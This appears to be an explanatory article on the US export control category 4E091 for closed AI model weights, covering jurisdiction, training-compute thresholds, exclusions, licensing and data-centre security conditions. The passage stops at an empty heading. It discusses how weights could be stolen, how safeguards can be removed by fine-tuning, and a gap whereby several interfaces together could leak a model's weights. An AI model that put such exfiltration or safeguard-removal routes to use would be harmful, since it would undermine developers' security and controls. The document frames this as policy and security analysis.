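# US export controls on AI model weights: category 4E091 of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, its withdrawal and its possible return

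## What are model weights, and how do US export controls work?

Export Control Classification Number 4E091 was an entry in the US export control regulations for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight AI models, those whose developers have not published the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, created the entry in January 2025. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry, and it deleted the entry in November 2026. No exporter faced enforcement under it. Anyone who wants to bring back a control on weights still has a full draft to start from, with definitions, a licensing policy and a claim of authority over some models trained outside the United States.

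### What weights are

An AI model is a computer program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user types or uploads. Its architecture is the design of those operations, and its weights are the numbers that determine how much each intermediate result counts. For example, a small unit of a network might receive the numbers 3 and 5. With weights of 0.2 and −0.1 and an added constant (called a bias) of 0.4, it outputs 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 = 0.5. Different weights would give a different output for the same input. A large model chains together an enormous number of these units. In the 2025 rule, BIS used "parameters" to mean any value learned during training, so the term covered biases as well as weights in the narrow sense.

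Before training, a model's output is close to noise. Developers feed it large quantities of data, an algorithm measures how good the outputs are, and the same algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that improves them. After a great many rounds the developer has a fixed list of numbers, and that list is most of what the money bought. In the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created 4E091, officials pointed out that architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while new weights for an advanced model take thousands of advanced chips and several months or more to produce. Someone who has the code and lacks both the weights and the chips has very little. (The argument is weaker against a rival who can train a comparable model.)

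Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, because they are a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. The copy works exactly as well as the original. One reason BIS gave for strict licensing was that people can store, copy and send weights with basic computer technology, so after a single diversion it would be hard to stop further copies from spreading.

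The other reason BIS gave is that access to the weights makes it easier to remove safeguards, the measures developers build in to stop a model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. BIS cited no study at that point, but the mechanism is fairly simple. Some safeguards are separate filters that run on the developer's own servers, and a person who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. In other cases, the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and a person who has the weights can train it further on new examples (known as fine-tuning) until it stops refusing.

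A customer who uses a model through a chatbot or a programming interface does not receive its weights. The customer's text goes to a server, which sends back an answer. The 2025 rule put no new restriction on this kind of access. BIS chose to control where the weights were stored and largely left use of the model unregulated.

### When an item is "subject to the EAR"

BIS issues and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the order in which exporters work through the regulations. An exporter first determines whether the item is "subject to the EAR". If it is not, the exporter can generally stop there, although US persons must still obey separate limits on helping weapons programmes. If it is, five facts decide what the exporter must do: what the item is, where it is going, who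 will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The phrase describes jurisdiction and nothing more. An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in its version of April 2026, an item can come within that jurisdiction by any of these routes:

- It is in the United States, even if only passing through. On the plain wording, a foreign developer's unpublished weights on a server in Virginia qualify.
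- It is of US origin, "wherever located".
- Its maker produced it abroad but built in more than a set share of controlled US content. The usual limit is 25 per cent of the item's value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations, and for some sensitive items any amount is enough.
- Its maker produced it abroad using specified US technology, software or equipment.

US origin is the most important basis for US jurisdiction over American weights held by a foreign company. It applies indefinitely, however many times the weights have changed hands. A Japanese firm that buys a copy from another Japanese firm therefore holds an item under US jurisdiction, even if neither has ever dealt with an American official. Complying with Japanese law does not excuse the firm from complying with the EAR, or vice versa. US officials might not be able to enforce that jurisdiction abroad, however.

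The last route is the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad can fall under the EAR because the factory uses specified US technology, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. In 2025 BIS extended this approach to model weights, reasoning that developers abroad train them on chips that are themselves subject to the EAR.

Technology and software are generally outside the EAR once they are "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are free of these controls because of this exclusion, which BIS also wrote into 4E091. BIS has narrowed the exclusion before for particular kinds of file, so some published encryption software and certain files for making firearms remain subject to the EAR.

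### From classification to licence

An exporter whose item is subject to the EAR next has to classify it. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 4 for computers, and the letter gives one of five groups, such as D for software and E for technology. The remaining digits indicate the type of control and distinguish entries. 4E091 therefore classified model weights as computer technology. This matters because some rules described below apply to technology and source code but not to compiled, machine-readable software.

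Exporters may classify their own items or ask BIS to do it, but a mistake does not excuse them from a licence requirement. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list get the catch-all label EAR99.

Each ECCN has one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism. For most entries, the exporter looks these up on the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons, where an X means that the export needs a licence. In an example from BIS, an exporter wants to send Chad an invented item worth $10,000 that is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a licence unless a licence exception applies. One exception in the example doesn't apply because it only covers shipments up to $5,000. Another might,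 so the exporter must check its conditions.

A licence exception lets anyone who meets its conditions export without applying for an individual licence. The chart played little part for 4E091, because BIS required a licence for every destination and offered a single exception, License Exception AIA.

Even an item with no ECCN of its own can need a licence because of who receives it or how it will be used. BIS describes each of its ten general prohibitions as conduct that needs either a licence or an applicable exception. The first three depend on the item's classification and destination. Prohibitions four to ten cover conduct such as supplying a banned end user or end use, or breaching the terms of a licence. General Prohibition 10 bars a person from proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Unless BIS provides otherwise, prohibitions four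 to ten apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and licence exceptions generally do not lift them, so deleting an item's ECCN does not remove all controls on it.

If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a stated policy. A presumption of approval means officials grant the licence unless they have a reason to refuse, while a presumption of denial means they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. BIS can change an item's review policy without changing its classification. For example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

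### The events that count

"Export" has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an upload. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. BIS treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person inspect an item can count as a release if the inspection reveals the technology.

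To reexport an item subject to the EAR is to send it from one foreign country to another. A release abroad to a national of a third country is a deemed reexport. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A company may therefore make an in-country transfer by putting a file to a new end use, even if the file stays on the same disk.

Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to a specified standard, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. But passing on a password or key, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same permission as passing on the technology itself.

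### One set of weights, from California to Osaka

Suppose a laboratory in California finishes training a model covered by 4E091 as the rule stood in early 2025. The weights are subject to the EAR from the start because they are in the United States. If the laboratory gives a copy to one of its engineers, an Indian citizen on a temporary visa, that is a deemed export to India, although BIS waived the licence requirement for employees of US companies.

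Next the laboratory rents a server in Tokyo and uploads the weights to serve customers in Asia. This upload is an export to Japan and needs permission. Storing an encrypted backup there would not have been an export if the laboratory had kept the key. But a model has to be decrypted before it can run, so the encryption provision is much more useful for backups than for working servers. Japan was one of the listed destinations, which were the United States and 18 partners that BIS treated as low-risk, so License Exception AIA might cover the upload if the parties met the security conditions. Otherwise, the laboratory could apply for a licence under a presumption of approval.

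A manufacturer in Osaka now obtains its own copy from the Tokyo server. The weights have stayed in Japan but have a new end user, so this is an in-country transfer. Their US origin keeps them subject to the EAR, so whoever hands over the copy must check the item, destination, recipient and use again. If the manufacturer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters outside the listed destinations, License Exception AIA is no longer available, even though both companies are in Japan.

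If the manufacturer later sends a copy of the weights to an office in Singapore, that is a reexport. If it shows the weights to a Brazilian engineer in Osaka, that is a deemed reexport to Brazil, unless one of the EAR's provisions for employees applies. If the manufacturer had only sent questions to the model in Tokyo and read the answers, it would not have received the weights and would have had no obligations under 4E091.

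### Short timeline

- January 2025: BIS published the rule that created 4E091, for closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations (computing steps). The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, amid protests from industry and US allies, according to the law firm client alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed on the books, and the regulations still contained the foreign direct product rule for weights in April 2026.
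- June 2026: On 12 June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, its own employees included, as Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported. Anthropic took both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The directive restricted access to the models, which 4E091 had left alone. A former State Department legal adviser, Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, discussed the controls as "unprecedented". The Commerce Department had lifted them by 30 June, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.
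- November 2026: A new BIS rule removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the 2025 rule with effect from 19 November. The main subject of the new rule was remote access to advanced chips, and in the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials did not mention weights.

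## Which models did the new category cover?

The heading of 4E091 covered "parameters" for an AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added three technical notes on how to count operations, as well as Notes 1 and 2, which excluded some models. Most of the difficulty in working out which models were covered comes from these notes, which in places differ from BIS's explanation in the preamble.

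BIS included no test of a model's capabilities or purpose. In the preamble it described its target as "dual-use" models and gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data. Yet the category would have covered a weather model trained with 10^26 operations and excluded a biology model trained with a hundredth of that, no matter how useful the biology model was for designing a pathogen. BIS also set no minimum quantity of weights, so the entry, read literally, applied even to half of a covered model's weights and to the small add-on file that some kinds of fine-tuning produce. It did not cover architecture, code or training data.

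### Counting operations

BIS illustrated the count with about the simplest network possible, a single layer in which every input connects to every output. For each piece of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the weights takes another four. So:

operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

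For a language model, a piece of data is a token (a word or part of one). A model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26. The formula is only an example, and developers of models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token would presumably count the operations actually performed. BIS also told exporters to count "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so a low-precision operation apparently counts as much as a high-precision one.

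Training after the main run counts too, including fine-tuning. A developer who stops at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes with another 10^25 has a covered model. Collecting and curating the training data does not count. BIS did not say whether abandoned runs and experiments count, which can use a lot of computing without producing any of the final weights. The natural reading is that they do not.

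### Models that learn from other models

Developers increasingly have reason to train on text that another model wrote (synthetic data), which complicates the count of operations. Technical Note 3 applied when more than ten percent of a model's operations involved training on unpublished data from a single data-generating model. The developer then had to add the operations spent on generating the data. If the data-generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it too.

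The counting rules strongly affect distillation, the practice of training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose a student is trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, and forty percent of those operations involve unpublished answers from a closed teacher. The teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and another 5 × 10^24 to write the answers. All three figures count toward the student's total, which is therefore 2.1 × 10^26, and 4E091 covers the student unless one of the exclusions applies. If the teacher had been an open-weight model, the total would be 10^25 and 4E091 would not cover the student. It would also not cover the student if only eight percent of the student's operations had involved the teacher's answers, or if somebody had published the answers.

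BIS counted different checkpoints (saved stages of training) and fine-tuned variants of one model as a single teacher, so a developer couldn't stay under ten percent by spreading the work among them. A developer using several closed teachers added only the training operations of the largest one, and never counted the same operation twice. It is unclear whether each teacher had to pass ten percent separately or whether their shares were to be added together. A student with twelve unrelated closed teachers, each accounting for eight percent of its training, would be covered only if the shares were added.

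The calculation may also be impossible in practice, because a company that collects answers through another company's programming interface may not know how many operations went into the teacher model.

Reinforcement learning fits the wording awkwardly. A model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The attempts could be seen as part of training or as a way of collecting data. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the main run, 3 × 10^25 on generating attempts and 2 × 10^25 on adjusting the weights. Counting the attempts raises the total from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. Technical Note 3 seems to require counting them in this example, because the model is training on unpublished data from its own earlier checkpoints and the share is above ten percent.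 Below ten percent, a developer could point to the exclusion for collecting data, and BIS could point to its instruction to count "all steps" of subsequent training.

Merged models are even harder to classify, because averaging the weights of two models can produce a working third one with almost no training. If both parents are closed models trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each, the merged model's total could be 1.2 × 10^26, 6 × 10^25 or roughly zero, and BIS did not say which. It did say that weights made abroad stay in the category after further training or modification, including fine-tuning and quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory). AGORA's archive copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes this note. There was no matching note for American weights, although the original operations would presumably still count.

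### The two exclusions

Note 1 depends on Note 2, which exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a changing threshold, called here the Note 2 figure. This figure was the number of operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model. A combination of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of ability) determined which published model was most advanced.

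This figure can differ from the number of operations that the open model's own developer used. If that developer used 4 × 10^26 operations and published methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10^26, the figure is 2.5 × 10^26. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's alert to clients, simplified the figure to the number of operations used to train the best open model. But it was right that the figure would "float upwards" as developers published better models. More efficient training alone would not lower it. BIS wrote that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could rely on it.

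Note 1 excluded published weights of any size from the category. It also excluded unpublished models that a company made by training published weights further, as long as the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the Note 2 figure, whichever was higher.

In the preamble, BIS gave the fixed part of the allowance as 2 × 10^25. The regulation itself, which is binding, sets it at 2.5 × 10^25, and ArentFox Schiff's summary gives the same figure. The larger number also fits the design better because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26, so the percentage takes over from the fixed allowance when the Note 2 figure passes the threshold in the heading. While the fixed allowance applied, a company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to an open model would be within the allowance under the regulation but over it under the preamble.

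Put together, with C for a model's total training operations, F for the Note 2 figure and A for any training added to published weights, 4E091 covered unpublished weights when:

- C was at least 10^26, and
- C was at least F, and
- for a model derived from published weights, A was more than 2.5 × 10^25 and also more than 0.25 × F.

### Four invented models

Each of these models is unpublished in its final form, and none of them learned from another model's output.

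- A closed model has 3 × 10^26 operations and the Note 2 figure is 5 × 10^25. The model is above the threshold and above the figure, so 4E091 covers it.
- Somebody then publishes a better open model, which raises the figure to 4 × 10^26. The closed model still has 3 × 10^26 operations, now fewer than the figure, so it leaves the category. Nobody has changed a single weight in it.
- A company adds 3 × 10^25 operations to a published model when the figure is 2 × 10^26. A quarter of the figure is 5 × 10^25, which is higher than the fixed allowance. The company has stayed within it, and its model is outside 4E091 however large the published model was.
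- A company adds 3 × 10^25 operations to a published model of 8 × 10^25 when the figure is 6 × 10^25. A quarter of the figure is only 1.5 × 10^25, so the fixed allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 applies, and the company has exceeded it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, above both the threshold and the figure. 4E091 covers the model.

In the last example, exceeding the allowance would not by itself have brought the new model into the category. If the published model had started from 3 × 10^25 operations, the total would have been 6 × 10^25, below the heading's threshold. The result also depends on counting the original developer's operations along with the company's own. The definition supports this, since "operations" includes pre-training and whatever follows, but a company that did not train the base model might have to estimate the original developer's operations.

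The closed model in the first two examples shows a more serious weakness. In the preamble, BIS described Note 2 as an exemption for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the note itself compares the number of operations used in training. If the developer of the 3 × 10^26 model had trained it badly, the model could be weaker than the best open model and still need a licence while the open-model figure was 5 × 10^25. If the developer had excellent secret methods, the model might be stronger than any open one and yet need no licence once that figure reached 4 × 10^26. BIS had every reason to expect this second, more dangerous error, because elsewhere in the preamble it said that closed developers had private methods that get more capability out of the same computing.

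### Who decides

A developer can count its own operations, but estimating the Note 2 figure requires choosing and weighting benchmarks, picking the best published model and working out how many operations it would take to match it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed exporters to classify their own models under Note 2 by relying on its published guidance, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, then a testing body within the Commerce Department. Exporters could instead send BIS a classification request, which it answers by telling the applicant which ECCN, if any, describes the item.

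The questions and answers on the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page for the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered chips, data centres and compliance dates but gave no Note 2 figure. Without guidance or an official opinion, an exporter who followed the wording strictly could only submit a classification request. ArentFox Schiff expected its clients to find it very difficult to compare a closed model with an open one, which seems reasonable.

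This hardly mattered in January 2025, because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure was therefore almost certainly below the threshold, and the exclusion exempted no models. It would have become a problem later, as open models grew and exporters needed officials to provide a current figure.

### Why BIS counted operations

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights and the amount of data and compute. BIS wrote that researchers disagreed about whether it was better to add weights or data, but generally agreed that more compute goes with better performance if the architecture stays the same. BIS also noted that developers fix a "compute budget" at the start of training. This is an advantage for a licensing system, because a company can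 know at that point whether the finished weights will need a licence.

The choice of 10^26 depended more on what officials could still control. According to BIS, a lower threshold would have been ineffective because companies were already storing the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered models of that size. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at 10^26, to lower the barriers to dangerous activities significantly. BIS gave no test results for models above the threshold to support this forecast, and it did not explain why the danger should begin at a power of ten.

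The phrase about architecture staying the same matters because architectures and training methods change. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After two years, what once took 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^25, and a closed model with the abilities that worried BIS falls well outside the category. BIS had a mechanism for raising the effective threshold but could lower it only by issuing a new rule. It promised to consider better measures as they became available. The count also leaves out computing after training, although letting a finished model work longer on each question can often improve its answers.

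Regulators could test a model's abilities directly instead of counting training operations, but the results would arrive only after training and depend on the choice of tests, and a company that wanted to avoid a licence would have a reason to make its model look weak. A count of operations comes from the developer's own records, and officials can check it roughly against the number of chips and the length of the training run. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but much less well as the whole definition, especially in a regulation that might stay unchanged for years. BIS partly accepted this when it included benchmarks in Note 2, although it used them only to exclude models from the category.

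### Why published weights were free

BIS exempted open-weight models partly because published technology is already outside the EAR. It also argued that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. BIS said that small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, governments and independent researchers could examine them for dangers, and small companies could build products in areas where the big developers had no expertise, such as translation software. Hardly anyone gets these benefits from closed weights, because only the developer, firms that negotiate access and people who steal the weights have them.

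The rationale for Note 2 was that people who want to misuse AI have little reason to steal a model if anyone can download a stronger one.

The exemption for published weights still seems strange. A US developer that wanted to send covered weights to a carefully vetted Swiss company faced a presumption of denial, because Switzerland was not a listed destination. But the developer could post the same weights on a public website without a licence, and anyone could then download them, including the armed forces of countries under a US arms embargo. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reports that several analyses call the exemption a "paradox" or a "loophole". It also gives the two usual replies, that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication, and that the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, is an obstacle because it has long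 protected computer code.

The reply about control is right that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) starts from the same point, but argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. A government could in principle require permission before the first publication, while the developer still controls the weights, so the practical objection doesn't settle the matter. The constitutional objection applies at that stage. Its strength is debatable for weights, because people write and read code to express ideas, but they don't read the trillion numbers that can make up a model.

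Commercial incentives probably limited the loophole. A company that has spent heavily on training loses most of its advantage by giving the weights away, and few would do that to avoid licensing paperwork. The exemption is a bigger problem when a developer wants to publish for other reasons, or when a foreign government encourages it to. A laboratory in China could then release a strong open model, raise the Note 2 figure and free a group of American closed models from US licensing. BIS would have answered that this was the intended result, because China would by then have an equivalent model. That is right if the Note 2 figure tracks ability, which is doubtful because a model's ability does not always match the number of operations used to train it.

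BIS kept its options open. It wrote that it was "not today" controlling open weights and that the government would go on watching for risks. (A leak raises the separate question of whether weights count as published when a thief posts them.)

### Which models would the old wording catch now?

BIS designed the category to cover almost no models in January 2025. It described 10^26 as the size of the next generation of models, and the law firm King & Spalding's alert *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) repeated that no known open-weight model had passed 10^26. That statement is now nearly two years old and can't be used to work out the Note 2 figure.

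BIS also wrote that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models "by several multiples each year". As a rough illustration, if the largest training run used 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 and the size tripled each year, it would reach 9 × 10^26 by the end of 2026. If open models were a year behind and their developers had used the best published methods, the Note 2 figure would then be about 3 × 10^26. With a six-month gap, it would be about 5 × 10^26. These figures are extrapolated from one phrase in a preamble and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

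Even so, they suggest that the newest and largest closed models of late 2026 would be well inside the old category. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are plausible candidates, but classifying either with confidence would require its actual total training compute and an official Note 2 figure. The Commerce Department avoided this calculation in June 2026 by using a directive to Anthropic that, as Khawam describes, named the two models.

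Coverage is less certain for closed models somewhat behind the leaders, because it depends on how far open models lag. A closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would be covered if open models are a year behind, but not if they are six months behind. No open-weight model would be covered, even one trained with far more than 10^26 operations.

Small closed models might make up more of the category than their size suggests. Developers have an obvious reason to train cheaper models on a flagship model's output. Technical Note 3 would add all of the flagship's training compute to a cheaper model's total if more than ten percent of the cheaper model's training used unpublished output from the flagship. A model small enough to run on a laptop could then need the same licence as the flagship.

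## What did the rule require before covered weights could be sent abroad?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 to any foreign country, and for each later reexport or in-country transfer. License Exception AIA let companies based in the listed destinations skip the application if they stored the weights securely. BIS explained that a worldwide requirement would let it impose conditions even where the risk was fairly low. Without that requirement, BIS would have had no obvious way to impose conditions on a data centre in Tokyo or Berlin.

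### How officials would have judged an application

An exporter who couldn't use AIA had to apply for a licence, and BIS gave three conflicting accounts of how it would review applications. In the preamble it wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for covered weights, to make sure that officials scrutinised each recipient. A page later it wrote that applications for listed destinations would get a presumption of approval, and all others a presumption of denial. The regulation itself, § 742.6(b)(14), has one sentence on the matter, which sets a presumption of denial for end users headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed destinations.

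The regulation takes precedence, so the statement about every application was wrong. BIS cited § 742.6(a)(12) for that statement, but the licence requirement is in (a)(13) and the review policy is in (b)(14). The sentence may therefore be left over from an earlier draft.

The presumption of approval is harder to place. It contradicts nothing in the regulation, which is silent about end users based in listed destinations, but it appears only in the preamble. A German applicant could have quoted it as evidence of what BIS intended, though probably could not have insisted on it. Strictly, the application started with no presumption either way. (The presumption of approval in the earlier example of a Californian laboratory with a server in Tokyo rests on the preamble alone.)

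The preamble also differs from the regulation in sorting applications by destination rather than by the location of the end user's headquarters. This difference matters whenever a company operates outside its home country.

| End user and place of storage | Preamble, on every application | Preamble, by destination | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company, Germany | Denial | Approval | No presumption |
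| German company, Brazil | Denial | Denial | No presumption |
| Brazilian-owned company, Germany | Denial | Approval | Denial |
| Brazilian company, Brazil | Denial | Denial | Denial |
| US company, China | Denial | Denial | No presumption |

License Exception AIA was not available for China, but the rule's plain wording set no presumption of denial for a US company that applied for a license to keep weights on its own server in Shanghai. This looks like an oversight. BIS could still have refused the license, and almost certainly would have.

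BIS was more lenient with chips than with weights. If a Brazilian company applied for advanced chips, BIS would presume approval until Brazil had used up a national quota. It set no such quota for weights. This difference is sensible because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, while a single leaked copy of the weights is enough to run one.

### Who could use License Exception AIA

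For weights, the exception had three conditions, set out in § 740.27(a)(3):

- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a listed destination.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and Country Group D:5.
- The weights would be stored in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748.

The supplement is a set of guidelines that BIS wrote for "validated end users", data centre operators it had approved in advance to receive chips. A facility storing weights had to follow the three paragraphs even if its operator had never sought that status. The sender had to make sure that the storage complied before using the exception, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an alert from the law firm Perkins Coie. Another firm's alert, Skadden's *US Commerce Dept. Rule Expands Licensing Requirements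 for AI-Related Materials* (2025), also treated the recipient's headquarters as the main test, so a qualifying company could hold weights well outside its home country.

The word "or" makes the headquarters condition ambiguous. A company headquartered in Osaka with an ultimate parent in São Paulo meets the literal condition, because its own headquarters are in a listed destination. But BIS settled the ambiguity in the preamble, where it wrote that nobody could use AIA to send weights to a company if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent's were outside the listed destinations. BIS also used this stricter test for chips in the same section of the regulations. A careful exporter would therefore have insisted that both headquarters be in listed destinations.

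A German company storing weights in Germany also had to meet the security conditions. The regulation's general authorisation for recipients located in listed destinations covers chips and their associated software and technology but not weights, which fall under (a)(3). In the preamble, BIS seemed to offer a simpler route for weights going to any recipient located in a listed destination, with no mention of secure storage, but the regulation contains no such route.

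BIS was unclear about what the sender had to tell the recipient. According to the preamble, anyone using AIA for weights had to give the recipient the weights' classification number, 4E091. The regulation includes that duty and a second one, to give written notice with each shipment that it is being sent under AIA. Both appear under a heading that limits them to chips and related items, but the text below it refers to the owner of weights, as if weights were covered too. An exporter could have avoided the question by putting the classification number and the notice in one email. Recipients of weights did not have to sign anything, whereas buyers of chips had to certify, among other things, that they would not rent the chips out to train covered models for companies based outside the listed destinations.

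Companies did not have to comply with the three security paragraphs until 15 January 2026, eight months after the compliance date for the rest of the rule, so under the rule's text a company could have used AIA in the meantime without meeting them. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still included the exception in August 2026, under the title *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

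### What the host had to have in place

Paragraph 14 covers the building and its general computer security. BIS required FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the programme US agencies use to approve commercial cloud services, plus nine more controls from NIST 800-53, the federal catalogue FedRAMP draws on. A FedRAMP-recognised assessor had to attest every year that the facility complied, and BIS could see the result. The operator had to analyse the threats to its site, install software and hardware to detect and defeat tampering, and have a procedure to prevent seizure of the chips. It also had to follow three sections of a US Defense Department building standard, keep windows out of the server core, and have either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time.

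Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The operator had to refuse unescorted access to people under US sanctions and to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for private companies from those places needed extra vetting. Paragraph 18 set no nationality test. The operator also had to run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse the weights.

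Most of the conditions specific to AI are in paragraph 15. The operator had to follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems, keep logs of use, and keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out the rate at which the interface needed to send out data and cap it at that rate. If the weights could be sent out at that rate in six months or less, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined API (a programming interface that accepts only certain kinds of request), reviewed and secured against attempts to extract the model.

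For example, the two-terabyte file of a model with a trillion weights could be sent out in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, at roughly 127,000 bytes (one megabit) a second. At four bytes per token, a chatbot would reach that rate while answering about 600 customers at once, at 50 tokens a second each. Any busy commercial service would therefore have to be a narrow API, which it normally is.

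BIS applied the six-month test to each interface separately, which leaves a gap. Ten interfaces that would each take a year to leak the file could together leak it in about five weeks, yet the test would not require any of them to be a narrow API.

### Would this have stopped a capable state?

The answer is probably no. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) with contributions from security staff at the leading AI laboratories, is the most detailed public account of what it would take. Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The draft describes such an operation as roughly 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

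The core of the BIS conditions is FedRAMP High. The complete SL5 standard will build on Impact Level 6, a stricter set of US military requirements that includes FedRAMP High, and add much more.

| | BIS conditions | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Outside connections allowed | No connection to any external network |
| Data leaving | Cap on each interface, set by its legitimate use | Hardware cap around the weights, set to make theft take too long |
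| Building | Parts of a military standard, no windows in the server core | Construction rules for intelligence facilities, shielding against electromagnetic leaks |
| People | Vetting plan and insider-threat programme | Five levels of vetting, two authorised people always present |
| Chips | Measures against tampering | Tamper protection, with weights decrypted only inside the chip |

The most important difference seems to be the limit on outgoing data. BIS let an interface's legitimate use determine its limit, so a service with more customers could send out more data. Thiergart and colleagues choose a physical limit based on the model's size, which holds even if an attacker has defeated every other defence. A thief with complete control of the servers would still have no quick way to get the weights out.

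It would be unfair to blame BIS for not requiring SL5, because nobody could have met it. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, and they note that current commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, called for a national effort to reach that level. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, places securing weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

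SL5 would also have defeated the purpose of the exception, which BIS wanted so that US developers could serve foreign customers from nearby data centres. The SL5 draft is mainly for a laboratory's internal work, such as using a model to automate AI research, and a server with no connection to the outside world can't respond to customers in Asia. BIS therefore had to accept some risk from a state willing to spend heavily.

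The conditions would still have given some protection against criminals, careless operators and most disloyal employees. A more serious weakness is that BIS applied them only to copies held abroad. A laboratory that kept its weights in California did not have to meet them there under AIA, so the original could have been less secure than a copy in Tokyo, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably try to steal whichever was easier to reach.

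### Employees, cloud customers and ordinary users

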